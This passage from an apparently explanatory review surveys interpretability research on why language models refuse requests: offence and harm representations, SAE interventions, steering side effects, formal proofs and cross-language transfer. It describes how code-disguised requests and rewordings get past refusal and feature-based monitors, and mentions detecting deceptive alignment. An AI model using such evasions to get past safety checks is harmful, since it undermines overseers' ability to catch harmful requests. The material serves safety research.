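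### Measuring the effect of offensiveness

None of these studies isolates offensiveness. The added-word experiment in *Which Words a Model Fears* comes closest to testing its effect on behaviour, but it did not hold the harm signal fixed. The slur feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is closer to a representation of offence, but the published test of it did not measure whether the model refused requests.

A mediation experiment could combine the two approaches. Suppose that researchers have found an offence direction that predicts human ratings beyond valence, arousal and frequency. They write pairs of harmless requests that differ only in whether one word is offensive. For each offensive version, they replace its projection onto the offence direction with the projection from its neutral partner:

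x′ = x + (p_neutral − p_offensive)r̂

In this invented example, the results are:

| Wording | Offence representation | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Unchanged | 10% |
| Offensive | Unchanged | 40% |
| Offensive | Held at its neutral value | 16% |

Offensive wording raises the refusal rate from 10% to 40%, an increase of 30 percentage points. Holding the representation at its neutral value lowers the rate to 16%. This removes 24 of the 30 points, so 80% of the effect passes through the representation. The other 6 points come from some other mechanism, such as a learned link between a particular slur and the words "I'm sorry".

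The 24 points could still depend on a judgement of harm. To test this, the researchers start with the neutral wording and set the offence representation to its offensive value. They then repeat the test while holding the harm representation at its neutral value. Suppose refusals rise from 10% to 30% in the first test. If they reach only 13% in the second, 17 of the 20 added points depend on the harm representation. If they still reach 30%, offence can cause refusal without a judgement of harm.

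With 100 independent requests in each condition, the 95% interval around the 24 points would run from about 12 to 36, so the representation might account for less than half of the effect or all of it. With 1,000 requests, it would run from about 20 to 28. Pairing the requests would probably narrow both intervals.

As controls, the researchers should repeat the replacement with random directions of the same size and with a valence direction. The pairs should also include offensive words not used to find the offence direction. If holding that direction fixed reduces refusals only for the words used to find it, the model may have learned to link each of those words to refusal separately, without a general representation of offence that causes refusal.

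## What these findings can guarantee about safety

A mediation experiment would measure how much offence contributes to refusal on average across the researchers' requests. A safety guarantee is a stronger claim because it covers every input in a stated class. For example, a test might find that a model refused 98% of 500 requests for bomb-making instructions, which is an average. A guarantee that the model refuses every such request shorter than 1,000 words would be false if it failed to refuse even one.

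A perfect test score is still only an average. Suppose a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests, drawn independently from a large collection. If it fails on a share p of the whole collection, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is about 5% when p is 0.03:

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If 100 tests produce no failures, the 95% confidence upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%. After n tests without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests.

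These limits apply only to requests like those tested, and attackers look for unusual ones. For example, after HARC training, requests disguised as code still succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B about three times as often as the four tested jailbreaks did on average.

Experiments on activations have the same limitation. Even if ablating a direction stops nearly all refusals in a test set, the model may still refuse other requests for reasons the test set did not cover.

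### Control without necessity

A feature can cause a behaviour without being necessary for it. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two features is active, one for slurs and one for violence. Activating the slur feature causes refusal, but switching it off does not stop the model from refusing a violent request. To guarantee that a behaviour cannot occur, developers need to block something the behaviour depends on for every input.

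In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) use "causal handle" for a feature that can change a behaviour and "complete bottleneck" for a set of features that the behaviour must pass through. They suppressed several behaviours by holding SAE features at fixed values, then tested whether the behaviours could return while the features stayed close to those values.

In the refusal experiment, researchers fixed a set of refusal features at a high value in Gemma-2B, a small chat model. This made the model refuse some harmful requests it had previously answered. They counted the original behaviour as recovered if the reply no longer opened with a refusal or safety warning. They also checked whether the reply was close to the original answer.

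| Suppressed behaviour | Cases | Behaviour returned | Close to the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests from AdvBench | 24 | 23 | 15 |
| Answering harmful requests from HarmBench | 43 | 43 | 19 |
| Choosing correct answers to questions about hazardous biology | 91 | 90 | Not applicable |
| Completing a sentence with the right name (GPT-2 small) | 37 | 37 | Not applicable |

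In the two refusal tests, the fixed features moved by an average of 13% and 11% of their overall size. In the biology test, they did not measurably move.

The refusal results are less dramatic than they appear from the figure of 23 out of 24. Only 63% of the AdvBench replies (95% interval 43% to 79%) and 44% of the HarmBench replies resembled the original answer. The samples are small because they include only requests that the model had clearly answered before and refused afterwards, and just 24 of 520 AdvBench requests met that condition.

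Holding more features fixed did not keep the model refusing. With 20 features fixed, the model stopped refusing in 42 of 45 cases, and 31 of the replies resembled the original. With 61 fixed, it stopped refusing in all 64 cases, but only eight replies resembled the original, probably because such a broad change damaged the model's text. In the main test, the recovered behaviour depended mostly on the part of the activations that the SAE cannot rebuild, so a monitor that reads only SAE features could miss it.

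The test shows that later layers can still produce the behaviour while the chosen features remain fixed, so the behaviour does not depend entirely on those features. This fits the earlier evidence of backup components for refusal. But the test required full access to the model's internals, so it does not show that a user could get the same result by writing a prompt, or that the model would bypass these features without intervention.

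How researchers trained the SAE can also affect whether a single feature appears necessary. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants, as a feature for a particular slur would. They used six models, from GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters to Gemma 2 9B, and three families of SAEs. They deleted one feature at a time and measured the change in the model's score for the matching word. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, deleting the feature lowered the score significantly more than deleting random features of similar strength did.

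Many of these effects are small. For ordinary nouns, the score fell by an average of 0.063, which lowers the odds of the word by about 6% if the other scores stay the same. For numbers, it fell by 0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41%. So a feature can pass this test of necessity even if the model can still produce the word without it.

With LlamaScope SAEs, the word stayed within twice its original rank at the same layer in 96–98% of cases after the deletion. With GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models, it did so in only 62–71% of cases. The two families cover different models, which may explain some of the gap. But SAE families also differed when tested on the same models. Across 627 matched words in two Gemma models, deleting BatchTopK features disrupted later layers more than deleting GemmaScope features did. A researcher who finds that a slur feature is necessary should therefore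 repeat the test with a different kind of SAE before concluding that the model depends on it.

### Side effects of steering

Steering that reliably changes refusal may also change other behaviour that matters for safety. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured this with five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered the models to refuse less, make fewer false or unsupported statements, or show less bias. They then tested each steered model on 18 datasets covering nine areas, including social behaviour, moral judgement and reasoning.

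If d₁ to dₙ are the changes in score on the n datasets outside the area they steered, their measure of side effects is

side effect = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out. If one score rises by 0.2 and another falls by 0.2, the average change is zero but the side effect is 0.2.

Suppressing refusal affected nearly every other area. Most consistently, the models agreed with users more uncritically and did more to prolong conversations. Scores for commonsense moral judgement fell by up to 26%. Steering against false statements changed how often models agreed with political opinions, by up to 25% towards the right in one case and 28% towards the left in another. The average side effect on reasoning was below 2%.

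One dataset measures whether models agree with toxic statements about demographic groups. Suppressing refusal made Llama's answers much worse but hardly affected Qwen's, so a model that refuses less does not necessarily endorse more toxic statements.

Applying refusal steering only to prompts that resembled the intended target reduced its side effects with little loss of effectiveness. This selective approach worked poorly for bias because the bias prompts were hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. Earlier work had found that steering towards refusal made models refuse everything. Siu and colleagues did not test steering in that direction, so their figures do not cover the side effects of making a model more cautious.

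### Proofs from mechanistic explanations

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of how small models work to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Each model had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and its task was to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models did this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying the number they attended to.

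There are only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could also check every one. Checking them all took about 2⁴⁷ operations and gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across 151 models. A proof that used part of the explanation took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, but guaranteed only 95.3% accuracy. An even shorter proof took about 2²¹ operations and guaranteed 70.2%, and some short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

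The guarantees weaken because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the model, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. For example, suppose 100 components each add an unexplained error of 0.01 in one direction or the other. If the errors are independent, their total will typically be about 0.1, but without information about how they combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 1.

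It is impossible to check a language model on every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. A proof of safety would therefore need an explanation of the model that is both short and nearly complete.

Researchers can rarely explain even very small networks that well. *AlgZoo*, from the AI alignment research organisation ARC, presents networks trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC judges an explanation partly by whether people can use it to predict the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as they could by testing random inputs. For a network with 10 parameters, a few calculations gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of random tests to estimate. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters,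 and ARC has not managed to fully understand one with 432. Llama 3.1 8B has about 250 million times as many parameters as the 32-parameter network.

ARC has since estimated the average behaviour of wide networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that good estimates of this kind for frontier models could catch deceptive alignment (a model only appearing to share its developers' aims) during training. But *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists trained networks as a key unsolved challenge.

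Formal methods can handle larger language models if the claim is narrow enough. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded the behaviour of attention heads in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which have 124 million and 355 million parameters. They mainly asked whether a head would still attend most to the same token after any small change to the input vectors. The largest changes in their main tests were only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates from these tests do not cover replacing even one word.

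Within that class, the method certified 70.2% of cases in the first layer of GPT-2 small and 47.9% in the second. Beyond the first layer, it relies partly on an error estimate from sampling plus a safety margin, so those results are not complete proofs. The certificates did show a difference, missed by ordinary inspection, between two heads that earlier researchers had both labeled as detecting repeated words. At one size of change, the method certified one head on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one sentence.

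Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the example of a request about growing a pathogen to show why small changes in wording matter. The most active features for the original request concern growing disease-causing organisms, but after a rewording they concern workplace culture. A safety system that checked only those features would let the reworded request through.

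To measure the problem, they replaced one word in each test sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst-affected layer, about 15 of the 20 remained for an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, and eight or nine for one on GPT-2. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, about ten remained for Gemma and two for GPT-2. The SAEs may not be the only cause, because GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-synonym changes.

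Ladner and Althoff then proved limits on how far an SAE's reconstructed activation could differ from the original, for every point in a region around a sentence. Extra training lowered the limit by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2, but they could still prove only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay in the top 20. Each proof covers a single layer, and combining them into a proof about the whole model remains future work.

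Other work makes the problem easier by restricting it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that simplified circuits match image models across a region of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) modifies models so that a solver can check an explanation of a circuit within a declared set of inputs. It explicitly does not aim to verify arbitrary language models.

Proofs about offensiveness or harmfulness are also limited by the lack of a formal specification for either, which larger computers would not fix. Gross and colleagues' approach can apply to any measure that has one, such as whether the output is the largest of four numbers. A proof could cover a substitute, such as a classifier's score, but it would not rule out the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier treated the student's question about the slur as an attack, a model could provably follow a rule based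 on its score and still wrongly refuse to answer.

### Uses that do not require a guarantee

An internal harm signal can help detect harmful requests even if refusal does not depend on it. For example, Zhao and colleagues built a detector from such a signal, and it caught many persuasive harmful requests that a separate safety classifier missed.

A detector adds less protection if it fails on the same requests as the model. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests and a detector misses 25% of all harmful requests. If the failures are independent, 2.5% of harmful requests get past both. If the same disguises work on both, up to 10% could. Some overlap is likely, since disguising requests as code lowered both the harm signal and the refusal signal in Llama 3.1 8B.

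False alarms matter too. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a detector that catches 75% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 75 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. Refusing every flagged request would mean refusing many harmless ones, so it would be better to use a flag to trigger a closer check.

Internal signals can also help developers work out why a model refuses a harmless request. If the model refuses the student's question while its harm signal is high, it has probably misclassified the question as harmful, and training on more examples of harmless quotation might help. If the harm signal is low, the cause is more likely to be a learned link between the slur and refusal, which developers might address by training the model to answer other questions that contain the slur.

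Finally, internal measurements can suggest which behaviour to test. For example, the ranking of words in Qwen3.5-4B showed researchers which words to try adding to harmless requests. They could check its predictions against the model's replies, so the ranking did not have to explain refusal completely.

### Stronger models and other languages

Most experiments that change whether a model refuses use open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, and outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on them because their developers do not publish the weights. Anthropic's studies of its own models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggest that large commercial models also have representations of harm and emotion that researchers can read. These studies do not show that the same directions would control refusal in newer models.

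Siu and colleagues found that steering methods ranked in broadly the same order on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. But these models span less than a fivefold range in size and come from one family, and differences between families can be large even at similar sizes. For example, steering against false statements moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

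The computing time that formal methods need can also grow much faster than model size. GPT-2 medium has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but Zhang and colleagues' method took about 2,700 seconds to certify one example in its second layer, compared with 22 seconds for GPT-2 small.

Newer models may also refuse differently. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, so the judgement that a request is harmful may form after the template tokens where many of these studies took their measurements. Better models may also separate quoted slurs from insults more reliably, which could weaken any link between offence and refusal. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments to find out, starting with the largest open models.

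There is direct evidence that refusal transfers poorly across languages. *Minionese* tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful requests in 18 languages, and varied how the requests were translated or written. It divided the languages into four groups by how much training text is available. In the group with the most text, which includes English, Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused in 80% of the combinations of language and wording. In the third group, it mostly refused in only 31%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure fell from 80% to 50%. These figures do not measure how harmful the other replies were.

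The models often still represented the harm. Probes separated harmful from harmless requests well in the first three groups, with an AUC of at least 0.85. A detector could therefore catch many requests that the models fail to refuse. But in some of the languages with the least training text, the probes did little better than chance in later layers. Each language also had its own probe, so the results do not show that an English detector would work in other languages. In the fourth group, the directions that represented harm were nearly perpendicular to the English ones.

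Offensiveness may transfer even less well than harm, because people in different countries disagree about which words are offensive. Researchers could test this with the ratings that Sulpizio and colleagues collected in 13 languages, by fitting an offence direction to the English ratings and checking whether it predicts the ratings in the other languages. Italian would be a hard test because of its blasphemies.
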